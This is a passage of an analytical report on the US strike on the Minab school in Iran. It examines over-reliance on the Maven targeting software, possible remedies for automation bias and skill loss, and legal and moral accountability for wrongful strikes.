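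The investigators found that people all along the chain had high confidence in the Revolutionary Guard label, but this doesn't show that three dozen people each checked it. A lawyer asked whether a naval headquarters is a lawful target will correctly say that it is, and someone estimating civilian deaths at a naval headquarters will not count schoolchildren. Both can do their jobs properly without checking whether the building is a naval headquarters.

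It is also unclear whether anyone asked for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. If Centcom requested vetting for Minab, the intelligence agencies presumably failed to find the note that one of their own analysts had left.

Centcom also had a team that checked a target's surroundings, who might be there, and whether there was a less dangerous way to strike. Cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced it from ten people to one, and no member reviewed Minab. The officials blamed the cuts but also a decision to leave the team out of the planning, so even a full team might have had no say. Such reviews had become routine but weren't compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the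 school.

### How much time there was

The strikes on Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long staff spent reviewing each target, because they did the reviews beforehand and many people worked in parallel. According to Berliner Zeitung, staff had a few days to reassess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, work that would previously have taken weeks or months. Maven also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Nobody has published a review time for individual targets in Iran to compare with the 20 seconds from Gaza.

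The size of the civilian-harm team could have affected how thoroughly it checked each target. If the team had to reassess 1,000 targets in five days, with each person working ten hours a day, ten people would have had roughly half an hour per target, enough to compare a recent picture with an old one and search for the place on the internet. One person would have had about three minutes per target, enough only to read the label.

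Defense One (2026) concludes from the strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that AI can help planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Faster software should leave more time for checking if the number of targets and the deadline stay the same. In Iran, however, there were very many targets and the deadline was close. Klare reports that the White House later counted over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, so the first day had about three times the daily average over the rest of that period.

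Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste over planned targets is harder to excuse than haste under attack, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. Her point seems right for Minab. A school building can't move, and according to The New Indian Express, the collapse of negotiations shortly before the attack left less time for the work. There may have been good military reasons to strike everything at once, before Iran could respond, but they would not explain why the list had to include fixed sites that nobody had managed to recheck.

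### What staff expected of Maven

The strongest evidence of over-reliance on software is a short passage in the Los Angeles Times article. The inquiry officials said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI, and that some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from.

If that is true, the lack of alerts from Maven would have reassured people for no good reason. This resembles an omission error, but the aid in the flight experiments was designed to give the alerts it missed. Some Centcom staff seem to have been waiting for a kind of alert that Maven was not built to give. They may have been attentive but wrong about what the software did, in which case accurate instructions would have helped more than a warning about complacency.

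Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its statement is compatible with the officials' account, because a system can work as its makers intended while its users expect more of it. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users quite often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

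After the strike, Palantir gave Maven functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would rule it out, and flag contradictions that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies but did not say how many. Nobody has said how many errors they miss or how often they raise false alarms. The addition suggests that Maven did not do this before, or did it badly. It also makes the earlier expectation of a flag reasonable from now on, so reviewers will give a missing flag more weight than they did in February.

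The passage does not specify how many people "some personnel" includes, and the officials did not say that anyone who handled the Minab file was among them. The officials may also have had reasons to spread the blame. An inquiry into Centcom that focuses on a contractor's product, old databases and staff cuts is less damaging to the commanders than one that focuses on warnings they set aside.

### The case that humans were to blame

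Six months earlier, Albergotti (2026) had reached a different conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite pictures to build target lists. He argued that AI would probably not have made the same mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it.

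Much of this has held up. A person had classified the site, and people had failed to correct the classification. But the title implies that either humans or AI must be to blame, when both share the blame if a person wrongly expects the software to check a record. Albergotti's sources also had less information than the inquiry did, and some of what they said describes what reviewers would normally do, not what anyone did in this case.

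According to one such description, human reviewers would have looked over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and would have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images if they noticed something odd. According to the later account, some staff were relying on the machine to alert them to anything suspicious. If both descriptions fit the Minab case, those staff were relying on a warning from a comparison that would run only if someone was already suspicious enough to request it.

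The claim that AI would have done better is hard to assess. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures don't measure the ability to notice that a building has acquired a playground, and the software may well have improved since. A simple search for schools near each target might have worked far better, but apparently the people who set up Maven had not configured it to run one.

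### Whether Maven recommended the site

The best available answer is that the school site, with its old label, went into Maven along with other possible targets and "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". It is unclear from this sentence whether Maven's ranking put the site among the recommended targets or planners did so with Maven's help. The label was older than Maven, so the system did not discover the site. Maven may have moved the school up a list, but nobody outside the inquiry can say how far.

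Other reports also don't establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators looked into whether AI models were to blame, and that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Military Times describes Maven as generating hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, which shows only that the campaign used the software heavily. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon has not publicly answered.

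Whether Minab is an example of automation bias depends on how the site was chosen. If Maven ranked the school highly and reviewers deferred to that ranking, Minab would be a commission error based on a machine's recommendation. If planners chose the site because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list, and used Maven to organise the work, they trusted a database entry that a person had typed. People trusted such entries long before AI, and calling that automation bias would stretch the term to cover any computer record.

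### Whether a slower manual review would have caught it

More time alone would probably not have been enough. The entry went uncorrected for years under the slow, manual process. A reviewer with a week, an old picture and the MIDB record would have found the record complete and the picture roughly consistent with it. Albergotti similarly writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

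More time and a fresh source would probably have been enough. One analyst had already spotted the change in 2019, apparently without help from the new systems. Anyone who looked could have found the wall, the pitch and the website. If analysts were updating mobile targets first, as CNN's sources say, a few more weeks might have let them reach the fixed ones. Waiting would then have helped more by getting someone to examine the site than by giving each reviewer longer to think.

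It is less clear what would have changed if the attack had gone ahead on the same date without Maven. Centcom could hardly have prepared over 1,000 targets by hand in a few days, so the list would have been shorter. This difference in volume is what worries Shereshevsky. A list of 200 might still have included Minab, because the Revolutionary Guard's naval sites were a priority, but with fewer targets to check, someone might have had time to look at it.

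The organisational view explains most of this record. People well above the reviewers set the deadline and the length of the list, left the databases unconnected, cut the civilian-harm team and, if CNN is right, approved records marked as old. The rubber-stamp view explains why three dozen people agreed, although they deferred mainly to a label and to each other. Over-reliance on Maven may have removed one more chance to notice the school, but on present evidence it is at most a contributing cause.

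The Minab strike provides very little evidence about deskilling. The Pentagon made Maven central to its work only in the year or so before the strike, so experienced analysts had little time to lose their skill at reading images, and no one has reported testing that skill.

The strike gives little support to the view that operators are wary of algorithmic recommendations, since nobody in the chain seems to have hesitated over the school. Defenders of this view could fairly ask how many other wrong targets the same reviewers removed from the list that week. Neither account gives that number, so they don't show how often the review failed.

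### The unreleased inquiry

The Pentagon's full report could show how Maven ranked the site, whether anyone requested vetting, who saw the warnings about old data and which images the reviewers opened. According to Cohen's article, the investigating officer sent findings to Centcom in April. In October, Hegseth's advisers were telling staff that they meant to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. No release of the report has come to light since.

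A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. As drafted, the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon calls the investigation unfinished.

Cohen's sources also say that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence again. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace it. Centcom had let only a handful of officers see what the service members involved told investigators, so commanders still launching strikes on Iran could not use that information to avoid the same mistake.

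## What reduces over-reliance and skill loss

Armed forces can change how their staff review recommendations without waiting for the Minab inquiry. Psychologists have tested several remedies since the 1990s, mostly on students in simple simulations and very rarely on serving personnel. The Israeli experiments on strike approvals tested explanations as a remedy, and the US Army tried a larger command post for Patriot crews. The other remedies are supported by evidence from students, pilots and doctors, or only by argument.

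### Teaching people how the aid fails

Skitka gave 144 students one of three briefings before the flight task, in which the aid again gave six wrong instructions.

| What the briefing covered | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| Students must check it | 3.31 |
| Students must check it, and how people come to make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

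Only the explanation of the errors made a statistically reliable difference, cutting commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary briefing. It didn't reduce omission errors, and the students who heard it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. Ordering students to check had no clear effect. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, but this changed nothing. An armed force that relies on a regulation or an on-screen reminder to make staff check may therefore gain very little from it.

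People may learn more from experiencing an aid's failures than from hearing about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced missed alarms, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

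The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors. But if people learn to catch only the kind of failure they practised on, an analyst who has trained with launchers that the software overlooked may still accept a false label on a lorry. Her training would also need to include false labels, decoys and out-of-date records.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result suggests that they can reduce it, at least during a short experiment. The effect may not last through the months an analyst works after a course, and the Pakistani doctors did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of AI training. A course is inexpensive, but someone should test afterwards whether trainees have become better at telling good advice from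 bad or merely reject more of both.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Another remedy is to make the analyst record her own judgement before the software shows its recommendation. This forces her to look at the evidence and makes any disagreement with the software obvious.

The West Point cadets and the dermatologists who used CORA both gave their own answers before seeing the advice. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so how much the order helped is unknown. The dermatologists' results show that people can commit to a right answer and still give it up quite often.

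In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied 199 people who used AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an armed force that chose software by user ratings might reject the safer version.

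This method makes people do some of the work twice, and nobody can search thousands of square kilometres of imagery before the software does. But the software could show an analyst a recent picture of a building without its label, and she could say what she thinks the building is. Someone who saw the Minab school this way might have noticed the football pitch before reading that the place belonged to the Revolutionary Guard. The method would also give analysts daily practice in reading images, which might slow their loss of skill. If doing this for every target took too long, doing it for a random tenth would still give them some practice.

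### Explanations

Explaining a recommendation may not help the operator see when it is wrong, though designers often hope it will. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Vered and others (2023) in which explanations did not reliably reduce people's acceptance of wrong suggestions and sometimes increased it. Earlier work by Dzindolet and others found that explanations tend to strengthen trust. Explanations made the Israeli military participants more thoughtful, but nothing published shows that these participants caught more errors.

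These results conflict less than they seem to, because only some explanations help the operator check the recommendation. "This vehicle resembles known launchers" mostly repeats the recommendation, while "This label rests on one picture from 2013" gives the operator something to check and a reason to check it. Designers could test for this by attaching explanations to both right and wrong recommendations. A useful explanation should make operators accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, while one that raises acceptance of both is only persuasive.

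### Questions and contrary evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools designed to make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. One is the reflection machine, software that questions the operator about a recommendation. Researchers have developed the idea for medicine, where the questions might be why the system suggested a diagnosis, what else could explain the symptoms, or whether the patient is unusual. An analyst might have to say what she would expect to see at a barracks that had closed, and whether she can see any of it.

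The other tool is the defeater, a signal built into the system that a recommendation may be wrong (Veluwenkamp and Buijsman 2025). An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data, for example by showing that the newest picture of a site is seven years old. A rebutting defeater offers evidence for a different conclusion, such as a school's website that gives the same address. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because they show the operator contrary evidence. For targeting, undercutting defeaters may matter as much, since often nobody has collected the contrary evidence yet. But a warning only helps if someone acts on it, and CNN's sources say that commanders approved strikes on Iran despite warnings about old records.

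People might trust the new tool too much, as they did the old one. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a reflection machine gives people less to defer to because it asks questions instead of supplying facts. This is only partly convincing, because a question about one weakness may suggest that the rest of the file is sound. Their argument also doesn't cover defeaters, which do supply facts. If analysts get used to seeing a warning whenever something is wrong, they may take the lack of one as proof that all is well. The checks that Palantir added to Maven after Minab carry this risk.

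Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Reflection takes time, so the tools are unsuitable for decisions that people must make within seconds. They would use a reflection machine at certain points in planning to aid thought, not to add another layer of approval. People may also come to treat the questions as a formality. To prevent this, they suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the operator wrote, perhaps generated by a language model, though they worry that exchanges between the model and its user could gradually become too easy. Too many defeaters could also overload people or teach them to ignore warnings, much as the Montreal doctors seem to have tired of their alerts.

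The paper argues for these tools but doesn't test whether they reduce errors in soldiers or anyone else. The closest evidence is from Skitka's experiment, in which the "Verify" prompt had no effect. A question about a particular picture could well work better than the same word shown every time. It would need a trial of several weeks, because operators may stop noticing the prompt as they get used to it.

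### Making people answerable for accuracy

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look harder at the evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 2000, using a similar flight task in which participants again knew that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always right.

Before the task began, the researchers made some participants accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their responses, and some only for tracking the moving target. A comparison group was not accountable for anything. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the results, participants accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than the tracking and comparison groups.

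Skitka and her co-authors described accountability as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine it in more complex ways. They thought automation bias came mainly from people saving mental effort. Participants who believed that computers make better decisions made somewhat more errors, but the link was fairly weak. In earlier work by Skitka, where people could easily see all the relevant data, such beliefs strongly predicted whether they followed wrong advice. Accountability may therefore do more for an operator who hasn't looked at the evidence than for one who has seen it and still trusts the machine over their own judgment.

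The tracking result is the most useful one for an armed force. If superiors judge a targeting cell by how many targets it produces in a day, its members are accountable for volume rather than accuracy. Reminding them that they are personally responsible may achieve little while superiors base their praise on the daily count.

Accountability has had mixed results in other experiments. It made no significant difference to the professional pilots Mosier and colleagues tested, perhaps because they already felt accountable. Officers might respond the same way. In a later experiment with an AI-based dashboard, telling decision makers about possible system errors made them check more thoroughly, but telling them about their own responsibility did not.

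*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* comes closest to a military task, although its participants were 52 undergraduates. They searched images in a simulated combat identification exercise with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among participants who were held accountable. This suggests that accountability can make up for a poor aid. It doesn't show whether accountability would keep people alert when the aid is wrong only once in 50 cases.

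Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier published studies of accountability in people working with automation. He noted that the presence of a researcher as an authority figure could have made participants in those studies more careful, and that nobody knew how long the effects last. In his own experiment, 40 people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half heard that the researchers were not collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and got different scores, so accountability may work without a supervisor in the room. But the experiment did not measure whether anyone caught wrong advice.

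Wilkins also cites a review of research on accountability between people, which found that it helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves but did not know to whom. Targeting staff usually do know. If an officer has to explain his decisions to a commander who wants a long target list, accountability could make him approve more targets. It would probably work better if an inspector from outside the command picked some approvals and rejections at random and asked the officer to explain them.

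### Working without the system

Practice is the obvious remedy for loss of skill. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers, but the rule sets no minimum amount of hand-flying. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to give pilots simulator training in flying by hand at low speed, coping with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall. The crew of Air France 447 needed the last two of these skills. Hand-flying on ordinary flights is still largely left to guidance and airline policy.

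These requirements make sense, but the flight studies don't show how much practice is enough. The Japanese and Polish endoscopists both kept doing about half their work without AI. Unaided detection fell only among the Polish doctors, and AI may not have been the cause. Working without the aid half the time may be enough to preserve a skill, but the evidence is mixed even for doctors, and nobody has published a comparable figure for analysts.

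Analysts would get more from practising on old target folders than from turning the software off during live work, because an instructor can choose cases where later evidence established what the site was. Half a day every two weeks would take up 5 per cent of an analyst's time, equivalent to one full-time analyst in a cell of 20. A cell could probably spare this time in peacetime but would find that harder during a war, when the practice might matter most.

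What people practise matters as much as how often they practise. The pilots Casner studied got no visible benefit from airline practice with puzzling instruments, and the Patriot crews' drills left them unprepared for confusing cases. Analysts should therefore practise on unfamiliar problems, including sources that disagree, new kinds of decoy and folders where the right answer is that nobody knows.

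A proficiency test with the system off would show whether the practice was working. Each analyst could take one on arrival and then once a year, with different folders of similar difficulty each time. The first score would show what she had never learned, and a later fall would suggest that she was losing skill. Armed forces need such scores because self-assessment is unreliable. Gillen's pilots, for example, were confident even though their skills were rusty. Instructors should keep ordinary practice separate from the graded test, or analysts may avoid practising, as some pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear flight data monitoring.

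### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security uses a testing method that could also work for military targeting. Software at many checkpoints inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then displays a message that the weapon was not real. Screeners see threats often enough to stay ready for them, and supervisors learn how many each person finds.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 recommendations a day and two of them are wrong. If supervisors add three planted errors, the error rate she sees rises to nearly 5 per cent, which gives her more reason to keep looking. She also learns at once whether she caught the planted errors, while she might never find out whether she caught the real ones. After 20 days she has seen 60 planted errors, enough to estimate the share she catches to within about 13 percentage points.

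The planted errors have to be realistic, because an analyst could score well on easy ones and still miss a good decoy. If Bahner and colleagues are right that people learn to distrust only the function that has failed, supervisors should also plant different kinds of error, such as missed targets and wrong labels. The most serious risk is that a planted target could point to a real place. The system would have to prevent anyone from assigning a weapon to it, whether or not the analyst noticed the error, and a single failure of that safeguard could kill people.

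### Vetting staff, limits and logs

A second reviewer helps only if they catch errors the first missed. If two people each catch 60 per cent of 100 errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84. But they may miss the same 40 if both rely on the same outdated picture. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students missed as many events as students working alone. The Army tried a larger Patriot command post, in one of the few tests of this kind on military crews, but the software changed at the same time, so the effect of the extra people can't be separated out.

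Vetting staff should therefore have their own sources and should not work for the people who nominate targets. They also need the authority to put a target on hold until someone answers their question, an authority the intelligence agencies do not have in US vetting. The cuts to Centcom's civilian-harm team show how easily a force can remove reviewers whose work is optional. Independent staff cost money and will sometimes delay a correct strike.

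A limit on the number of targets per reviewer would protect the time that all these checks need. At ten minutes per target, a reviewer with six hours a day can handle 36, so a list of 1,000 takes 28 people one day or seven people four days. A commander who wants the list sooner has to find more reviewers or shorten it. Without a limit, he can give each reviewer less time, and nobody has to admit making that choice. The ten-minute figure is arbitrary, and a force could set a better one by testing how many planted errors its reviewers catch in two, five and twenty minutes.

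Limits per reviewer have weaknesses too. Reviewers may not use the time, and a force that hires enough of them can still attack as many targets as it likes. These limits therefore do little to address Shereshevsky's worry about the total scale of destruction. Addressing it would require a limit on the list itself.

Logs can show whether reviewers use their time to check recommendations. They should record what each person opened, how long it stayed open, what the system recommended and what the person decided. A count of overrides alone would not show who was checking. Logs can also make over-reliance worse. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that when people have to justify every departure from a recommendation, disagreeing becomes harder and the system's output becomes the default. Asking for reasons on a random sample of both approvals and rejections would avoid rewarding agreement. Auditors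 could re-examine that sample by hand to find out which decisions were right.

### What the checks cost in speed

Armed forces bought these systems largely to act faster, and critics of slower review can fairly argue that delay can also lead to deaths. A mobile launcher may fire or drive away while an analyst answers questions about it. A crew facing an incoming missile may have no time for any of these remedies, so the benefit has to come from earlier training and better software settings.

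The objection is much weaker for buildings that planners choose days ahead, since some of the time the software saves could go into checking. Early gains in speed may also make a system look better than it is. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher reports that people relied more over time on aids that gave them direct answers than on aids that helped them deliberate. When the advice was later wrong, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. This is a brief account of the researcher's own work, but it is a reason to keep measuring errors long after a system's first successful exercise.

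A force could also reserve the slowest checks for high-risk targets. An extra 15-minute check on each of 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, while checking only 100 of them would take 25 hours, or about three analysts for a day. That is little extra work for a planned attack, and US doctrine already directs vetting towards the riskier targets.

High-risk targets are hard to identify. Anyone sorting by database label might have put the Minab school among the safer cases. The force has to sort targets by facts that don't depend on the label, such as the age of the newest picture, the number of separate sources, or whether a search finds a school or clinic nearby. Checking a random sample of the remaining targets would help to show whether the sorting works. Fifty extra checks would take about 12 more hours, but if 2 per cent of the remaining targets were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain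 no errors more than a third of the time. A clean sample on one day would therefore be weak evidence, and the force would have to combine samples over weeks before trusting its list of safe targets.

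## Who answers for a wrongful strike that a person approved

A force could adopt all of these checks and still approve some wrong targets. Suppose software lists a warehouse as a missile store. An officer authorized to approve strikes reads the label, looks at the accompanying picture and approves after 40 seconds, sincerely believing the label. The building is a furniture depot where several families have taken shelter, and the strike kills 12 people. A newer picture, two clicks away, showed washing lines in the yard, a sign that people might be living there.

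Whether such a strike broke the laws of war is a separate question from who must answer for it. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines the first question and leaves American accountability to a sequel.

### What the officer had to check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States never ratified the treaty, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

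The officer decided on the attack, so the duty applied to her. It is less clear whether it applied to the analyst who confirmed the label a week earlier. Switzerland once held that these duties fell only on commanders at battalion level and above, but it gave up that position in 2005.

When Britain ratified the treaty, it defined a feasible step as one that is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The officer could easily have opened the newer picture, so she probably failed in her duty. An officer with 300 targets to clear before dawn would have a better defence. The failure would then be that officer's commander's, because he planned the attack and could have shortened the list or found more reviewers.

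A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar view. It called the duty to verify targets high but not absolute, and said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. On this reading, a force can fail in its duty before any officer sees a target, for example by leaving its database out of date.

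Software makes more checks feasible by saving time. An officer who gains hours this way can hardly say she had no time to look at a second image of the target, unless those hours were filled with more targets. The duty to do everything feasible may even require using good software. If a program finds schools near targets more reliably than staff do, a commander who leaves it switched off may have breached that duty.

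Bo and Dorsey worry more about the extra targets. Dorsey has also argued that these systems put pressure on the "reasonable commander" standard, which lawyers use to judge whether expected civilian harm was excessive. If every commander in an army relies on the software's estimate, doing so may start to look reasonable even when the estimate is poor.

Another rule requires a site to be treated as civilian if there is any doubt about it, according to the University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability*. The treaty's version covers only places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools and houses. Over-reliance weakens this safeguard because an officer who trusts the algorithm's label has no doubts. A court could address this by asking whether a careful officer would have had doubts.

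### Why an honest mistake is rarely a crime

Failing to verify a target breaks the law of war but is not in itself a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. An officer who approves a strike on a civilian building that she believes is a military target does not intend to attack a civilian object. Under the statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable, so an operator who fully trusted the software has a better defence than one who doubted it.

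US Central Command reasoned similarly in 2016, when it said that the 2015 strike on the Afghan medical facility was not a war crime because it was unintentional. The military disciplined 16 people and charged nobody with a crime.

The harder cases involve recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. Additional Protocol I treats "wilful" attacks on civilians as a grave breach. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, a general in the siege of Sarajevo, and held that wilfulness includes recklessness but not mere negligence. Judges at the International Criminal Court have mostly read its statute more strictly, requiring that the accused wanted the result or was practically certain of it.

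Bo examined this crime in a 2021 article on autonomous weapons. She places the difficulty largely in the mental element, since people who use such weapons would typically be risking civilians' lives without wanting them to die. Her point applies at least as well to an officer who approves a recommendation. An analysis of Minab in Lawfare takes the broader view that people who acted recklessly enough may be guilty of a war crime.

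The table shows how the officer would probably fare under each reading.

| The officer's state of mind | Broke the duty to verify | Crime if recklessness is enough | Crime on the strict ICC reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked everything within reach and was still wrong | Probably not | No | No |
| Never opened the newer picture and had no doubts | Probably | No | No |
| Suspected the label was wrong and approved anyway | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
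| Knew that only civilians were there | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues call strong is hard to place in this table. Suppose the officer opens the newer picture, sees the washing lines and decides that the software must know better. She is reckless if she still thinks she may be wrong when she approves the strike, but only careless if she has talked herself out of her doubts, even though she had better evidence than an officer who never looked. A prosecutor would have to prove her state of mind partly from her own account, which could be as misleading as those of the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire.

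National military law can go further than international courts. A US officer can face a court-martial for dereliction of duty through simple neglect. That charge would fit the officer in the example quite well, but it is a minor one given that 12 people died.

### What a commander can be guilty of

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if he knew or should have known of his subordinates' crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and an officer who approved a wrongful strike in good faith did not commit one. The software's mistakes don't count either, because a program can't commit a crime.

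A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the commander committed a crime himself, for instance by giving the order. He may well have known more than the officer did. Suppose he knows that one name in ten on a list is wrong and still tells officers to approve the names without examining the intelligence, as the Israeli officers described with Lavender. If the errors are independent, the chance that a list of 50 names has no errors is about half of one per cent, so he is practically certain that he is ordering attacks on some civilians, even though he doesn't know which names are wrong. Under the ICC statute, a person intends a result if he is aware that it will follow "in the ordinary course of events".

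Taken alone, this argument would also make careful commanders guilty. A commander whose staff get only one target in 100 wrong is just as certain of at least one mistake after about 525 strikes, and nobody thinks this makes every long air campaign a crime. The commander with the list of names differs because he ruled out a check he could have allowed. That sounds like recklessness, which the strict reading may exclude. No international court seems to have decided a case like this.

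### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is guilty. Under the rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible if the act is attributable to it and breaks one of its obligations. Armed forces are part of the state, so the officer's failure to open the picture is attributable to the state. The state then owes full reparation, which can include compensation for the families.

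Lawyers disagree about whether the state has broken any rule if the officer and her superiors did everything feasible and were still wrong. On one view, a reasonable mistake is not a breach, and the families have no legal claim.

In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but chose the wrong building, and databases that should have caught the mistake still had the embassy at an old address. The committee that reviewed the NATO campaign advised against a criminal investigation. It said that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency. The CIA dismissed one officer, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later $28 million for the building.

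In 1996 the United States also agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air 655, without accepting legal liability. China and Iran could press claims as states, and Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. Families whose government is weak, or is currently an enemy of the United States, usually have no one to press a claim for them, and American courts seldom hear claims about combat.

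In her 2016 article *War Torts*, Crootof proposed making states pay for serious harm in war on a basis similar to tort law, which lets people claim compensation without proving a crime, as after a car accident. She later argued that the lack of accountability is an old problem that AI has made more visible, because armies have always killed civilians by accident and rarely had to answer for it. The Belgrade strike supports her argument, since it involved no AI and its causes were much like those reported for Minab.

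A state might treat such payments as a running cost and change nothing. But the payments would not depend on finding a culprit, so the officers involved would have less reason to hide what went wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is moral as well as legal. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know roughly how it will behave. When a machine learns from experience and changes its own behaviour, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, so he argued that it is unfair to blame them.

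Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked who could be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned of the system's limits and can't foresee everything it learns. The commander ordered the weapon into action, but the machine chose the target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

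With a decision-support system, a person chooses the target, which seems to close the responsibility gap. It does in the warehouse case, where the officer is at least partly to blame because she had control and could have known better.

Responsibility is less clear when the software has combined dozens of data feeds into one ranking and the officer has no independent source to check it against. She has control in the sense that she can refuse a strike, but she has no good reason to refuse this target rather than the one before. If the ranking is wrong, she looks responsible because she approved the strike, but she lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires.

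One reply is that whoever fields a system accepts its known risks. A commander who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells will go astray, and he is still responsible for the ones that do. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), argued similarly that commanders share responsibility for what autonomous weapons do because they set the conditions in which the weapons operate. Sparrow had anticipated this reply and thought it unfair to the commander once a machine really chooses its own targets. His objection is much weaker for decision support, where commanders also decide who reviews the recommendations and for how long.

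The reply is strongest when somebody has measured the risk. A commander who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong has accepted that rate. If a new enemy decoy raises the rate to three in ten, he hasn't knowingly accepted the extra errors. But he could have kept testing the system, and he should have expected some change because adversaries have long used decoys. Only an error that competent testing would have missed seems to leave a gap in responsibility, and such errors are presumably a minority.

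Blaming the commander may still not satisfy the victims' families, because the commander is to blame for taking a risk across thousands of targets, and the families want to know who is responsible for the strike on one particular building. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish a gap in culpability from a gap in public accountability, where officials can't or won't explain to citizens what happened. A state could close the gap in public accountability by publishing its inquiries, even if nobody deserved punishment.

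### The moral crumple zone

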